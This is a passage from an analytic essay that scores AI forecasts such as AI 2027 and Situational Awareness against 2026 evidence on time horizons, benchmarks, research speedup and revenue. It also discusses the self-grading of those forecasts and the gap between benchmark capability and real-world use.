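By August 2026 the estimate had risen. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put progress at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. They wrote that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of that pace and in early 2028 at 60 percent. Both dates are consistent with the scenario reaching this milestone at about the start of 2027. Counting from the scenario's superhuman coder in March 2027 instead gives October 2027 and June 2028. The earlier starting point is defensible because Lifland and colleagues describe the superhuman coder as a somewhat harder milestone, but it puts the "mid-2027" date in August.

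A bigger problem is that this method assumes real progress will lag behind the scenario by the same proportion throughout. Progress in the scenario speeds up because AI takes over more and more of the research, and in February AI's contribution to research was one of the measures running behind, so the delay could grow. When the project allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, its February dates for the whole sequence moved from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

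The people who wrote *AI 2027* also grade it. For the August grading they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 because these were old, which removed the poor SWE-bench result from the average. Some of the improvement from 65 percent may come from changes like this. They also reported that their forecast of public attention to AI had the largest numerical error, and that China had not merged its AI companies into a national project by mid-2026, though the scenario said it would. Self-grading is common in this field. Epoch AI wrote its review of the AI Digest survey with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and Cotra works for METR, whose measurements determine whether Cotra's forecast was right. Most of these graders have been candid about their mistakes, but outsiders would probably make some different choices about what to count.

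### Dates that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts toward later dates in 2025 and toward earlier dates in 2026. In February 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By April, each had moved his median earlier by more than a year.

The AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the April change. Kokotajlo had cut the estimated doubling time of the 80 percent horizon from 5.5 months to 4, after METR improved its tests and measured new models. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, from three working years to one. A rough calculation shows how much each change matters. Getting from 1.5 hours to three working years takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Asking for only one year saves another 6 months. So most of the shift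 comes from the faster trend, but a quarter comes from a judgement about how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 seemed. (The project's model also assumes that later doublings go faster, which is why its dates are earlier than these.)

In August the dates barely moved, and extrapolating coding uplift and revenue gave much the same result as extrapolating time horizons. But Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. This makes the forecasts harder to score. If governments restrict AI development in 2027 and no Automated Coder appears, nobody will be able to tell whether the date was wrong.

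In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR tentatively found that AI had caused about 80 percent of a doubling in the pace of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read this as a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone, which is consistent with taking 80 percent of the doubling on a multiplicative scale (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). They calculated that a speedup of this size put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this outcome had been below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

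Everyone in the group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of one arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The expert panel's date for a similar milestone is decades later.

Being five months ahead after 19 months corresponds to a pace multiplier of about 1.3. August's figure of 0.7–0.9 averaged many measures, while the November one covers only AI's effect on research at one company, so the change doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over the autumn. METR said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. By the same calculation, that would put AI's share between 1.2 and 2.4. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had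 several plausible interpretations.

The new dates also differ by method. Fitting the project's full model to the 1.7-fold speedup gives a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. A shift of a year or more after a single report shows that the August forecast was too confident about the date, though updating on evidence is better than ignoring it.

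### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series made the case for AGI by 2027. A mid-2026 scorecard grades its main predictions. Its author runs a website with up-to-date grades and did much of the research with an AI model.

| Prediction | Grade in mid-2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI outpaces college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year | On track |
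| Investment accelerates toward a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of the projection |
| Openly available models fade as leading companies keep their methods secret | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

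Two of the three successful forecasts were about what companies put into AI, which is easier to predict than the results. The third is based on benchmark scores, such as 83 percent on a test of knowledge work.

The "wrong" grade is open to dispute. By the scorecard's estimate, the best open models were only three to six months behind the leaders, and they were much cheaper. A reader who took the essays to claim only that the very best models would stay private could count the prediction as correct. The stricter grade makes sense because Aschenbrenner's national security plan depended on other countries being unable to get similar AI soon afterwards. Revenue also fell short of the roughly $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner had sketched. The most generous count in March 2026 was about $60 billion.

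### Do people underestimate capability and overestimate effects?

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI models are getting more impressive at the rate the optimists predicted, but more useful only at the rate the sceptics predicted. If he is right, forecasts have tended to underestimate how fast capabilities would improve and overestimate how fast their effects would follow. Sorting the results above by outcome partly tests this.

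| | Beat the forecast | About as forecast | Fell short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Capability** | Mathematical Olympiad, MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, LiveCodeBench Pro, OSWorld, Cybench | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | SWE-bench |
| **Effects** | Revenue in the AI Digest survey, investment in *Situational Awareness* | OpenAI's revenue in *AI 2027* | Public concern, OpenAI's valuation, revenue in *Situational Awareness* |

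The claim about capability holds up fairly well, though it depends on who was forecasting. Superforecasters and the expert panel predicted much slower progress than occurred. The AI Digest's respondents, who expected fast progress, were close on average, but both they and *AI 2027* overestimated progress on SWE-bench.

These tests all have answers that a computer or an examiner can check. AI looks weaker on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly, but the best agents still can't complete most of its projects.

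*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. Its September numbers imply that the models' time horizon, the length of task they complete with 80 percent success, is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests give the same models horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027* implies horizons more than 110 times as long.

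This is strong evidence that a horizon on METR's tasks doesn't carry over to daily work, but the 80 percent threshold may exaggerate the gap. Real requests can fail because the instructions are wrong or the task is impossible. If 15 percent fail for such reasons, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If 20 percent do, even a perfect agent would only just reach it. OpenAI's agents completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, which would be surprising if they were useless on tasks longer than 12 minutes. Still, METR's trend was too optimistic as a forecast of unaided office work.

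The claim about effects holds up less well, because revenue is an effect and most people in the AI Digest survey underestimated it. It might be better to separate effects that need only a willing customer from effects that need many people to change their minds. A programmer can start paying for an AI agent in minutes. Public concern, as measured by the survey question that both AI Digest and the AI Futures Project tracked, barely changed even as spending on AI multiplied.

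Revenue can also grow very fast without AI spreading evenly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of more than $500 million by September 2025 and more than $2.5 billion by April 2026. Much of that money comes from software developers, who face few of the obstacles that hospitals and courts do. The forecasters who underestimated AI revenue may therefore have underestimated adoption in software, and we can infer little from their error about whether they also underestimated it elsewhere.
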